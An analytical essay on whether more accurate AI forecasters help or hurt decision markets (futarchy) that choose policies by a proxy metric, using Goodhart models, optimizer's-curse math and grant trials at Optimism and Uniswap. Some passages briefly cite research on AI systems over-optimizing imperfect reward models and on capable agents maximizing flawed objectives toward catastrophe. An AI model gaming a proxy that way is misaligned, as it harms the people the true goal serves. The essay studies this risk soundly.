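# Whether More Accurate AI Forecasters Increase or Reduce Proxy Damage in Decision Markets

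## How a decision market turns forecasts into policy, and how a metric can mislead it

In a decision market, people bet on what will happen if a particular policy goes ahead. The prices serve as forecasts, which an institution either consults when choosing a policy or commits to following. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea on April 25, 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he describes it as a combination of two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information and that information is worth most when it bears on a specific decision. For most of the time since 1996, he found few organisations willing to try it, and some trials have begun only in the last few years.

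Hanson calls a government that uses such markets to choose policies "futarchy", and his slogan for it is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define an official measure of national welfare, traders bet on which policies will raise it, and the policies the traders favour become law.

The choice of policy then depends on an official number, the metric, and no metric captures everything people care about. Traders make money by predicting the metric. AI forecasters, programs that estimate how likely future events are, could take over much of that work and might do it more accurately than people. More accurate prices would help an institution avoid many mistakes in predicting the metric, but they would also help it find the policies that score highest because the metric leaves something out.

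### From a bet to a policy

A hypothetical city judges its policies by median household income five years from now. Residents also value health, clean air and free time, which the metric leaves out. If nothing changes, median income will be $60,000. The council is considering three proposals: a larger bus network, an evening college, and a freight hub that would run day and night beside a residential district.

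For each proposal, the city opens a market in a contract that pays $1 for every $1,000 of median income if the city adopts that proposal. A trader who buys the bus contract for $61 collects $62 if the city builds the network and median income is $62,000. If the city picks something else, the exchange cancels the trade and refunds her $61. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a market on a rejected policy has nothing left to settle, because the event it was about can no longer occur. Because of the refund, she neither gains nor loses if the buses never run, so she only has to estimate what income will be if they do. She buys if she expects the contract to pay more than its price and sells if she expects it to pay less, and the price settles near what people with money at stake jointly expect.

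Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, gets the same result from two slips of paper. One slip pays the metric, scaled to lie between zero and one dollar, if policy N goes ahead. The other pays one dollar if N goes ahead. Write p(N) for the chance that N goes ahead and E[M | N] for the expected value of the metric M if it does. The slip that pays the metric is then worth p(N) × E[M | N], and the slip that pays a dollar is worth p(N). Traders who swap one for the other will do so at the ratio of the two values, which is E[M | N]. The chance of adoption cancels out, so a proposal that looks unlikely to pass does not get a low price for that reason alone. (The price remains a conditional estimate, which *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* distinguishes sharply from the causal effect of adopting the policy.)

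In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that a policy become law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare, as defined by an official measure. The word "clearly" allows for short-term fluctuations in prices. In a corporate example from the 2007 paper, a board must dismiss its chief executive if the company's stock price conditional on dismissing him stays above the price conditional on keeping him for 90% of the last week of a quarter. Where several options compete, each gets its own market. For a central bank, Hanson imagines three markets a week, on raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone. The city also runs a market for each option, including a fourth for doing nothing, and adopts the option with the highest price.

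*Open-Source Government*, a popular magazine article by Hanson (2009), sketches a decision market in which anyone can propose a policy by paying a deposit, and receives ten times that deposit if the city adopts the policy. Bets pay off years later, once officials have measured the outcome, though traders can sell their positions before then. The scheme therefore pays both people who predict the metric well and people who propose policies that traders expect to score well on it.

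The city example uses a crude metric so that the omissions are easy to see, and Hanson would not recommend that metric as it stands. He usually starts from GDP and suggests adding leisure, health and environmental quality. He grants that national accounts "leave out a great deal", and even a longer list of measures would omit some things.

### Two errors between the price and what residents want

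We can compare income with welfare by measuring both in thousands of dollars. We define a household's welfare as the income that would leave it equally well off at today's levels of health, clean air and free time. The invented figures below show the city's choice when its forecasters are inaccurate.

| Option | Price (P) | Metric (M) | Welfare (W) | Forecast error (P − M) | Proxy gap (M − W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
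| Do nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus network | 65 | 62 | 68 | +3 | −6 |
| Evening college | 63 | 64 | 61 | −1 | +3 |
| Freight hub | 61 | 69 | 54 | −8 | +15 |

Forecast error is the difference between the price and the metric's later value. The proxy gap is the difference between the metric and welfare for a given policy. Together they make up the whole distance between what the market shows and what residents get:

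P − W = (P − M) + (M − W).

A better forecaster of income shrinks P − M but doesn't change M − W, because the hub brings noise, diesel fumes and night shifts no matter how well anyone predicts the income it generates.

At the prices in the table, the bus network wins because traders overestimated its effect on income, and their mistake leaves residents much better off. With perfect forecasters, prices would move to 62, 64 and 69, the freight hub would win, and welfare would be 54 instead of 68. Each proposal's proxy gap would stay the same, but the city would adopt a different proposal and therefore face a different gap.

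I have no wish to suggest that forecast errors are generally this lucky.

Forecast errors can do harm just as easily. Suppose traders had priced the hub at 66 when it would have left income at 58. Better forecasters would then have spared the city both the lost income and the fumes.

Most of the evidence for speculative markets concerns only forecast error. Hanson's 2007 paper reports that betting markets beat major national polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales 6 times out of 8. These results are good reasons to expect P to be close to M, but they are not evidence about how far M is from W.

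### What selection does to a metric

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People use the name loosely for several different failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them and give small models in which a regulator cares about a goal G (welfare, in the city's case) but can only see a metric M. The regulator accepts every state of the world in which M reaches a threshold c.

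Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four and the only one that nobody can avoid. The model is

M = G + noise,

with the noise drawn from a normal distribution. A proposal with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had a lucky draw of noise, so its G will tend to fall short of its M. If welfare and noise are independent, both normal, and equally spread out across proposals, then a proposal that scores $8,000 above the average delivers on average only $4,000 worth of extra welfare. The average welfare of policies at each level of the metric, written E[W | M], is the welfare curve, and in this case it is a straight line with a slope of one half. It still rises. With independent normal noise it never turns down, whatever the spread, so a city that faces only this effect should go on choosing the highest score and expect to be somewhat disappointed.

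Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. The usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds at extreme scores, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens.

In the case they call model insufficiency, the metric simplifies a relation that holds everywhere, and the simplification fits well only in the range people have observed. They write M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is a state of the world and G′ is the error from the simplification. Suppose a policy that adds d thousand dollars to income really adds d − 0.05d² to welfare, because more and more of the money comes from longer hours. The error is then 0.05d². For an income gain of 2, the error is 0.2, and a statistician with data from ordinary policies might never notice it. For a gain of 10, welfare rises by 5, which is its maximum, and for a gain of 20 it doesn't rise at all.

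A change of regime is a break in the relation itself:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. For the city, suppose that a = 65, x = 0 and y = −15, because income can be pushed past $65,000 only through heavy traffic and night work. A score of 64 then corresponds to welfare of 64, and a score of 69 to welfare of 54. Above the break, welfare again rises with the score, but a policy would have to score more than 79 to beat the one that scored 64. Data from below the break would never reveal the drop, whereas a careful enough study of ordinary policies could in principle detect the 0.05d² term.

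Hanson defends GDP as a metric by arguing that people in high-GDP nations are plainly better off than people in low-GDP nations, and that a country which consistently adopted the best policies for long-run GDP would probably become much richer and happier within decades. The comparison between nations is persuasive, but none of those nations used a market to choose policies that raise GDP. We therefore can't tell from it whether GDP would still track welfare in a country that chose every law for its predicted effect on GDP.

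The remaining two types involve more than selection. Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, such as when a teacher raises grades by rewriting them. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims exploits the metric, knowing that the regulator will act on it.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that how much these problems matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the metric, which is why they think the problems are especially critical for AI. In a decision market, much of that power comes from forecast accuracy. A rule that adopts the policy with the highest price selects only weakly for the metric if the prices are mostly noise. As the prices become more accurate, the same rule selects for it more strongly.

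### Three questions that can have different answers

Whether more accurate forecasters make things better or worse could mean any of three things:

1. Does the welfare of the chosen policy rise?
2. Does proxy damage grow?
3. Does the result fall below the status quo?

Proxy damage is the welfare lost by choosing policies by a metric instead of by welfare itself, assuming forecasts of both are equally good. This assumption separates losses caused by a bad metric from losses caused by bad forecasts.

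In the city example, the effect of more accurate forecasts on welfare depends on how much the freight hub is worth to residents. That value varies here, while the bus network's welfare stays at 68 and the college's at 61. At one extreme of forecast accuracy, traders know that the proposals would raise income to 65 on average but cannot tell them apart, so the prices tie and the city draws lots. At the other extreme, they forecast income perfectly and the city chooses the hub.

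| Welfare from the hub | Average welfare when the city draws lots | Welfare with perfect forecasts of income | Proxy damage with perfect forecasts | Result against the status quo of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 65 | 66 | 2 | 6 above |
| 63 | 64 | 63 | 5 | 3 above |
| 54 | 61 | 54 | 14 | 6 below |

Under blind forecasts, proxy damage is zero in every row, because an equally blind market on welfare would choose at random in the same way. It rises in every row when forecasts become perfect. In the top row, residents still gain 1 from the better forecasts, but they would have gained 3 from equally good forecasts of welfare. A rise in proxy damage therefore does not prove that better forecasting hurt anybody. In the middle row, better forecasts do lower welfare, but the city is still better off than if it had done nothing. Only in the bottom row would the city have done better to do nothing.

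Better forecasts can also raise welfare but leave it below the status quo. In a city that starts at 60, the three proposals might be worth 50, 46 and 54 to residents. If the one worth 54 scored highest on income, perfect forecasts would raise the average result from 50 to 54, still below the original 60.

A city that already has a decision market and is considering paying for better forecasts should ask how they would change the welfare its chosen policies produce. Proxy damage measures how much the city could gain from a better metric. Someone who doubts that the city should have a decision market at all will want to compare the market's choices with the status quo and with what the council would have chosen on its own.

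### The Goodhart objection and Hanson's reply

Sunil Suri objected in *Politics With Skin In The Game* that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into the core of government, with people optimizing the chosen value regardless of the consequences. Lizka V (2021) argues in *Issues with futarchy* that measures that capture much of what people care about, such as surveys of how they feel about their lives, are easy to corrupt. Figures such as GDP or life expectancy are harder to corrupt but miss more, and policies will exploit what they miss. As a caricature, Lizka V imagines a law that makes everyone spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills.

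National accountants leave bare transfers out of GDP, so that particular law would not raise it. A participant in the discussion of *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* gave an example that would. A parent who looks after her own child adds nothing to GDP. If she pays a neighbour to do it, and he pays her to do whatever he would otherwise have done in that time, GDP rises even though the same work gets done. The city's income figure has the same flaw.

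In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson argued that democracy already runs on an indicator, since politicians pick policies to win votes, and people try to game votes too. Every system has some measure that decides who wins, so having one is not an objection to futarchy in particular. On the related complaint that citizens may vote badly on values, he replied that a fair test of any reform does not require it to solve every problem, only to avoid making the unsolved ones worse.

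Lizka V thinks one version of this reply, that having no explicit measure might be worse than having a flawed one, is largely false. The argument is a thought experiment about American colleges that care only about their place in an official ranking. They would pay people to apply, hire staff to teach one tiny class each and build terrible gyms. If the committee switched to figures that are harder to game, such as graduates' earnings, a college might close every department except engineering and computer science. This makes it plausible that pursuing a measure single-mindedly is worse than pursuing it half-heartedly. But these colleges both invent the tricks and carry them out, and nothing restrains them. Traders in a decision market only rank what others have proposed, and a city using one would still have courts and a council that could restrain it.

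In *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015), Jeff Kaufman observed that many people who fear an AI that maximizes an imperfect statement of human values also like futarchy, though it too sets an indifferent optimizer to work on a stated measure. Commenters replied that futarchy moves at human speed, that people would ignore a ridiculous result, and that voters can amend the measure when it goes wrong. However, Hanson notes in *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* that each revision adds another kind of asset to those in circulation, because every bet pays out in the measure that was official when the trader made it. He takes this as a reason to limit how often the measure changes.

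Hanson is right, in his reply to Suri, that every system has a measure. His reply leaves open whether optimizing that measure more sharply makes things better or worse, and his own test for reforms depends on the answer. Elections optimize less sharply because one vote covers hundreds of issues, but a resident who coughs all night can vote against the freight hub even if no formula includes coughing. A decision market with accurate forecasters takes the policies one at a time and finds the highest-scoring option in each contest. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson hopes for a form of governance that reliably achieves whatever feasible goal people assign to it. If the city assigns median income, that reliability gets it the freight hub whenever the hub scores highest. The same reliability is worth having if the highest scorer is usually something like the college, which raises income and leaves residents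 slightly better off, because a less precise system would miss some of those gains.

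## What better forecasts gain when welfare rises with the metric

With only three proposals, we can choose figures that make better forecasts either help or hurt the city. A model that draws many proposals from a known distribution is harder to rig. The simplest such model assumes that proposals with a higher metric are, on average, better for people. In that model, more accurate forecasts always raise welfare, but they also raise proxy damage.

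### The base model

An institution receives N proposals and will adopt one. Each has a metric M and a welfare W, scaled so that the average proposal scores 0 on both and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between them. If ρ = 0.6, we can write

W = 0.6 M + 0.8 Z,

where Z is a separate normal draw that stands for everything about the proposal that the metric doesn't register.

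Traders don't see M. The price P is M plus independent random noise, and the traders' accuracy r is the correlation between P and M across proposals. At r = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.73, so the traders' errors cause more of the variation in prices than differences in M do. At r = 0.9 the standard deviation is 0.48. The institution adopts the proposal with the highest price.

Write e_N for the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning price therefore lies, on average, e_N standard deviations above the average price. Part of any high price is luck, and a proposal priced k standard deviations above average has an expected metric of only r·k. The winner's expected metric is therefore r·e_N. Each unit of metric brings ρ units of welfare on average, which makes the winner's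 expected welfare ρ·r·e_N. (Animal breeders use much the same formula when they select on a trait that is easy to measure in order to improve one that isn't.)

For 100 proposals and ρ = 0.6, with each figure rounded separately:

| Accuracy (r) | Winner's metric | Winner's welfare | Proxy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
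| 1.0 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

An equally accurate market on welfare itself would deliver r·e_N of welfare, and choosing on the metric delivers (1 − ρ)·r·e_N less. Because M and W have the same spread here, this shortfall is also the gap between the winner's metric and its welfare. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the shortfall grows from 0.50 to 0.90, while residents' welfare rises by 0.60. At every level of accuracy, the shortfall is 40% of what a welfare market would deliver, so it grows as that amount grows.

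The chance that the winner is worse for people than the average proposal also falls, from about 22% at r = 0.5 to about 6% at r = 0.9.

These gains are hard to get in other ways. An institution stuck at r = 0.5 would need more than 150,000 proposals, instead of 100, to reach a welfare of 1.35, because e_N grows slowly. It could also look for a better metric, one with a higher ρ. At r = 0.5, raising accuracy by 0.1 adds 0.15 to welfare, and raising ρ by 0.1 adds 0.13. At r = 0.9, the same increase in accuracy still adds 0.15, but the increase in ρ adds 0.23. So once forecasters are good, improving the metric raises welfare more than improving the forecasts by the same amount.

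*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about normal distributions. It uses "benign" for the case where the goal and the discrepancy are both normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Pushing the metric up then pushes the goal up too. The base model meets this condition, since at ρ = 0.6 the discrepancy M − W has a variance of 0.8 and the goal has a variance of 1. The condition is stricter than necessary here. At ρ = 0.3 the discrepancy has a variance of 1.4, and welfare still rises with the metric, but more slowly.

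*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against an imperfect substitute for human judgement, derives a similar result, in which true quality rises steadily with the measured score if the two differ only by well-behaved independent noise. True quality did not rise steadily in the paper's experiments, so the cause had to be something other than such noise.

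### Why any rising welfare curve is enough

The result doesn't require welfare to be linear in the metric. Let g(M) be the welfare curve, and suppose that it rises everywhere and that M and P are still normal. More accuracy then always raises the winner's expected welfare.

To see why, rescale the prices so that their standard deviation is 1, which leaves their order alone. A proposal with price P beats its N − 1 rivals with probability F(P)^(N−1), where F(P) is the probability that a single rival has a lower price. Multiplying by g(M), averaging, and adding up the equal contributions of the N proposals gives the winner's expected welfare:

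N · E[g(M) · F(P)^(N−1)].

The factor g increases with the metric M, and F^(N−1) increases with the price P. We can build any increasing function from upward steps, so the expected product is a weighted sum of the probabilities that M exceeds a and P exceeds b, for different thresholds a and b, plus terms that accuracy doesn't affect. When M and P are normal with fixed spreads, a higher correlation between them raises each of these joint probabilities, and therefore the expected product.

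The welfare gain can be small. Suppose residents need the metric to end up above average and don't care how far above. The winner meets that need about 92% of the time at r = 0.5 and almost always at r = 0.9. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases the metric by a standard deviation but barely increases welfare.

The proof also assumes that the traders' errors are unrelated to welfare. Suppose a crowd misreads the contract and bids up whichever policy is best for residents, so that P = W. Its accuracy about the metric is only 0.6, but the policy it picks yields a welfare of 2.51. Replacing it with ordinary forecasters of accuracy 0.9 would cut that to 1.35. No real crowd would misread the contract so completely, but people who will live with a policy may slightly favor the ones they want, and a program trained only to predict the metric is less likely to have this bias. If so, switching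 from people to programs would raise welfare by less than the formula implies.

The earlier city example violates a different assumption. Welfare fell as income rose among the city's three proposals, so the proof does not apply.

### The optimizer's curse, and who has a reason to correct it

People who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to be disappointed by it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In their illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

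The same curse affects raw prices in the base model. At r = 0.5, the winning price averages 5.02 and the winner's metric only 1.25. At r = 0.9, the averages are 2.79 and 2.26. With more accurate forecasts, the metric falls short of the price by 0.53 instead of 3.76, but welfare falls short of the metric by 0.90 instead of 0.50.

Traders have a reason to remove the shortfall from price to metric. A trader who notices that contracts priced at 5 usually pay about 1.25 can sell them at a profit, and her selling pushes the price down. In this model, the right correction multiplies each raw price by r². Prices are calibrated when they match the average payout at every level, and the winning option's metric then doesn't fall short of its price on average. Statisticians make the same correction when they pull each noisy estimate towards the average of its group. According to *The optimizer's curse*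 (2026), Smith and Winkler and another paper a year later both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the individual options and the spread of the group together. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for online experiments at Meta, where picking a treatment and estimating its effect from the same data inflates the estimate.

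No contract pays traders to make the corresponding correction from metric to welfare. A trader may know that a proposal with a metric of 2.26 will be worth 1.35 to residents, but the contract pays 2.26, so she would lose money by selling it for less.

Applying the same discount to every proposal wouldn't change which one is chosen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. A coach can use Bayesian reasoning to lower his expectations of the tallest candidate, but he will still draft that player because he has only height to go on.

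Discounts differ between proposals, though, and then calibration does change their order. Suppose a familiar kind of proposal has a raw price of 2 and a novel kind has a raw price of 3, but traders' accuracy is 0.9 for the familiar kind and 0.5 for the novel one. After correction the proposals are worth 1.62 and 0.75, so traders who bet for money will rank the familiar one first. Now suppose two proposals have perfectly forecast metrics of 2.0 and 1.5, but the metric tracks welfare with ρ = 0.3 for the first kind of policy and 0.9 for the second. Their expected welfare is 0.60 and 1.35, yet the institution adopts the first, and nobody can profit by pointing out the mistake.

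A forecaster with a good record across all proposals can still be miscalibrated on the winning one, even when forecasting only the metric. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data from randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment it ranks highest has no effect. The model has the wrong functional form, and its errors occur where past data are sparse, so optimizing over its predictions selects a treatment that it gets wrong. A trader who made the same error could lose money and learn from it, but only after the institution had adopted the policy.

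Overestimating the winner is a different failure from picking the wrong one. Smith and Winkler also varied how far apart the true values of the three options lie, and their *Correction* (2007) to the paper's figures gives these results:

| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
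| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the chooser gets the best option nearly three times out of four but still overestimates the chosen option by about half a standard deviation. The original paper put this overestimate at 0.22. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the winner's value or avoid passing over a better option. In a decision market with a fixed number of prizes, only the ranking affects the choice.

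### Optimism's grant market

Optimism maintains software for a family of linked blockchains, the Superchain, and gives grants in its own token, OP. In March 2025 it let a decision market choose some of the recipients. The metric was total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of assets users have deposited with a project. For each of 22 projects, traders forecast how much its TVL on the Superchain would grow in 84 days if it received 100,000 OP. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received that amount. Optimism's Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, ranked the same projects separately.

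Participants risked no money. Optimism explained beforehand that they would receive play tokens, with more for established contributors, and use them to buy UP tokens if they thought a forecast was too low or DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The 30 best forecasters later shared 10,000 OP, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025). Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counted 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades after removing 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

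These are the projects that either method placed in its top five:

| Project | Traders' rank | Forecast growth in TVL | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
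| Reservoir Protocol | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The prices were very poor forecasts of the amount of growth. They implied a total of about $239 million for the traders' five picks, but a commenter on the findings put the actual figure at about $31 million. Optimism also puts the overestimate at roughly $200 million. Even so, the traders' five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's.

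An error shared by all the proposals' forecasts doesn't change which proposals win. Optimism would have given grants to the same five projects if every price had been eight times too high, or $40 million too high. Much of the error at Optimism probably was shared. Every market opened at $50 million, traders lost no money on wrong forecasts, and participants in the discussion of *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* complained of implausible growth forecasts for some very small projects. Real money would have given traders a reason to bring the prices down. Lower prices would have mattered a great deal if Optimism had also been asking whether any of the projects deserved a grant, because comparing a grant with no grant depends on how high the forecasts are, not just their order.

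Other errors did affect the ranking. One participant in that discussion found that swapping their 100 play tokens moved the price noticeably, and hesitated to sell because it would change the top five. Another group reported that teams could easily coordinate in favour of their own project. A few trades decided whether Polynomial or Silo received the money, because fifth and sixth place were only about $36,000 apart on forecasts of $41 million (0.41237 and 0.41201 on the market's internal scale).

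Optimism credits the traders with finding the two projects whose TVL grew most, but they also chose the worst performer that either method selected. The two lists shared two of their five picks, so the $32.5 million gap comes from the three picks on each list that differed, and mostly from Balancer & Beets. The council had placed that project sixth, one point short of its top five, and a random draw of five from the 22 projects would have included it 23% of the time. I think this is weak evidence that the traders ranked projects somewhat better than chance, and hardly any evidence that they can beat a committee. *InfoFi Domain*, a report by the market's operator, claims a 219-fold advantage in growth per OP spent, but the ratio is that large only because the council's figure, $0.28 per OP, is close to zero.

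The comparison with the council has another weakness. One commenter said the council had received little more than a list of names, with no plans for how the projects would use a grant. The commenter recommended random selection as a better control. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

### What the deposits left out

Those figures all concern the metric. Nobody measured how much good the grants did, but participants found several cases where TVL did not track anything Optimism might want.

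TVL is measured in dollars, but many deposits are in assets whose dollar prices change. A project that holds 10,000 ether at $2,000 each has a TVL of $20 million. If a tenth of the ether leaves and the price rises to $2,700, its TVL rises to $24.3 million. Something like this happened to Balancer & Beets, the trial's standout project. A council member wrote in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that it had lost TVL when counted in ether, and that most of the growth came from prices. A forecaster who foresaw ether's price would have ranked projects partly by how much ether they held, which has little to do with a grant. This would have made the forecaster more accurate about M, possibly without teaching them anything about W.

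Rocket Pool's case involves both a forecast error and a proxy gap. Traders forecast that its TVL would grow by $59 million, but it stayed at $0. Rocket Pool issues a token, rETH, that people can deposit with other projects, and there was apparently some confusion between bringing more rETH to the Superchain and raising the TVL counted under Rocket Pool's own name. Traders who read the definition closely would have ranked the project last, however much rETH its grant might have attracted. Better forecasting would therefore have removed the forecast error but not the proxy gap.

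The traders also forecast total growth after a grant, not the growth the grant caused. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* used the near tie around fifth place to compare projects just above and just below the cutoff, with daily data going back to December 2024. Grants seemed to raise TVL, but after adjusting for each project's earlier growth, the effect was no longer statistically significant, though it remained positive. With only 5 funded projects and 17 others, this doesn't establish that the grants had no effect, but it does suggest that traders had largely picked projects that were already growing. One participant described doing this by betting on the project as a whole, and remarked that it favours mature projects that may need a grant least.

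Suppose that in the base model, growth without a grant has a standard deviation of $10 million across projects, the extra growth from a grant has a standard deviation of $2 million, and the two are independent. If Optimism cares only about the extra growth, the correlation between metric and welfare is about 0.2. The welfare curve still rises, so more accurate forecasts still help, but even perfect forecasts of the metric would bring only about a fifth of the benefit of perfect forecasts of the extra growth.

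### Later trials

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto exchange, tried to fix that problem with a real-money market in July 2025. Geer (2025) describes how traders forecast the TVL of each of four lending projects with and without a $100,000 grant. The grant went to the project with the largest difference between the two forecasts. Twenty-nine forecasters traded a little over $70,000, and the winner, Morpho, finished with an average TVL of $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. That forecast was much closer to the actual level than Optimism's. But the contract on Morpho without a grant never paid out, so nobody can check the forecast difference that won Morpho the grant. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, also lists a separate $250,000 commitment to Morpho for lending incentives on the same blockchain, so the growth is even harder to attribute to the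 market's grant. Geer also warns about complexity and insider bias.

The Uniswap Foundation had planned a second market with two grants of $400,000 each, according to its *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, but Geer's September review describes only the first market. Optimism dropped a futarchy programme from its plans for the following season, and its *S8 Governance Fund Missions* left open whether to run another trial. Members of GnosisDAO, a crypto collective, have since approved *GIP-145*, a proposal posted by kas.eth for a nine-month pilot in which markets estimate how each proposal would change the price of the collective's token. Voters will see the estimate next to the ballot and can ignore it.

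## How better forecasts overshoot when welfare falls at extreme scores

In the base model, better forecasts always raise welfare because policies with higher scores are better on average, even at extreme scores. Suppose instead that welfare rises with the score up to a peak and then falls. An institution with poor forecasts rarely gets far past the peak, because much of its winning proposal's high forecast is luck and the actual score is lower. With excellent forecasts, it gets the extreme score it selects for, which can be far enough past the peak to reduce welfare.

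### Why the curve might bend

The city can raise median income by a few thousand dollars with little sacrifice from residents, for example through faster buses to better-paid jobs or evening classes that qualify people for them. Once these opportunities run out, more income has to come from longer hours, night shifts and traffic close to homes. People give up their least valuable free hours first, so each additional hour they give up is more valuable to them than the last.

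The city's earlier rule has this shape. When income rises by d thousand dollars, residents lose health and free time worth 0.05d² thousand dollars. They lose $50 worth with the first thousand dollars of income gain, $950 with the tenth and $1,050 with the eleventh.

In the units of the base model, the rule becomes

W = M − c·M².

The status quo scores 0 on both measures, and the average proposal leaves income unchanged. If the proposals' effects on income have a standard deviation of s thousand dollars, then c = 0.05s. Standard deviations of $2,000, $6,000 and $10,000 give c = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. So c depends on the proposals as well as on the residents. If proposals start to have larger effects on income, the bend gets sharper even if residents need as much sleep as before.

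Welfare peaks at M = 1/(2c), which is an income gain of $10,000 in all three cases. I have left out the separate draw Z, because it averages to zero and doesn't affect expected welfare.

### The best accuracy

Rescale the prices so that their standard deviation is 1. For N proposals, the winning price then averages e_N, as before. Write q_N for the average of its square, which is about 6.47 for 100 proposals. The winner's metric is r times its price plus an independent surprise with variance 1 − r². The average of M² is therefore r²·q_N + 1 − r², and the winner's expected welfare is

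r·e_N − c·[1 + r²·(q_N − 1)].

The benefit grows in proportion to r and the cost in proportion to r², so the cost eventually catches up. Expected welfare is highest at

r* = e_N / [2c·(q_N − 1)].

If this comes to more than 1, perfect forecasts are best. If it comes to less than 1, any accuracy above r* is overshoot, meaning that a further gain in accuracy lowers expected welfare. For 100 proposals:

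| Accuracy (r) | Welfare, c = 0.1 | Welfare, c = 0.3 | Welfare, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (drawing lots) | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.86 | 0.57 | −0.73 |

With the gentlest bend, residents gain from every improvement in forecasting. With c = 0.3, welfare peaks at 0.66 when accuracy is 0.76. Going from there to perfect forecasts raises income by about another $3,600 but leaves residents worse off by the equivalent of $550. This loss is small, and residents still do better with perfect forecasts than with an accuracy of 0.5. Proxy damage is larger, because a market with perfect forecasts of welfare would deliver about 0.83, and choosing by income instead leaves residents 0.27 worse off.

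With c = 0.5, the best accuracy is 0.46, which yields 0.07. Above an accuracy of 0.62, the city would do better by adopting nothing, and above 0.92 it would do better even by choosing at random.

At the best accuracy for c = 0.3, the winner's metric averages 1.92, which is past the welfare peak at 1.67. This happens because better forecasts also make the winner's metric less variable. When the welfare curve bends, variability lowers average welfare, since a result one unit above the peak loses as much welfare as a result one unit below it. A city that stopped improving its forecasts once its average winner reached the peak would stop too early, at an accuracy of 0.66.

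Better forecasts can cause overshoot even when the metric correlates strongly with welfare. Across all proposals, the correlation is 0.92 when c = 0.3 and 0.82 when c = 0.5. It was only 0.6 in the base model, where better forecasts always helped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference group doesn't establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. Here the correlation mostly reflects ordinary proposals, but the city adopts one with an extreme score.

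Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows how each policy would turn out and maximizes a flawed objective. They compare it with a baseline, the best policy someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true goal. However little information the objective may carry about the true goal, the agent can beat the baseline with some objective within that limit, provided that a constraint keeps it close enough to the baseline policies. Without the constraint, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than the baseline unless its objective carries an enormous amount of information. They interpret the usual constraints as limits on what the agent learns about its environment, so capability in their sense is closely related to forecast accuracy.

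Their conclusion about catastrophe is harder to apply to decision markets. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and an extension relaxes this only within groups of equally good outcomes. Their agent can also choose any possible policy, whereas a decision market ranks policies that people have listed.

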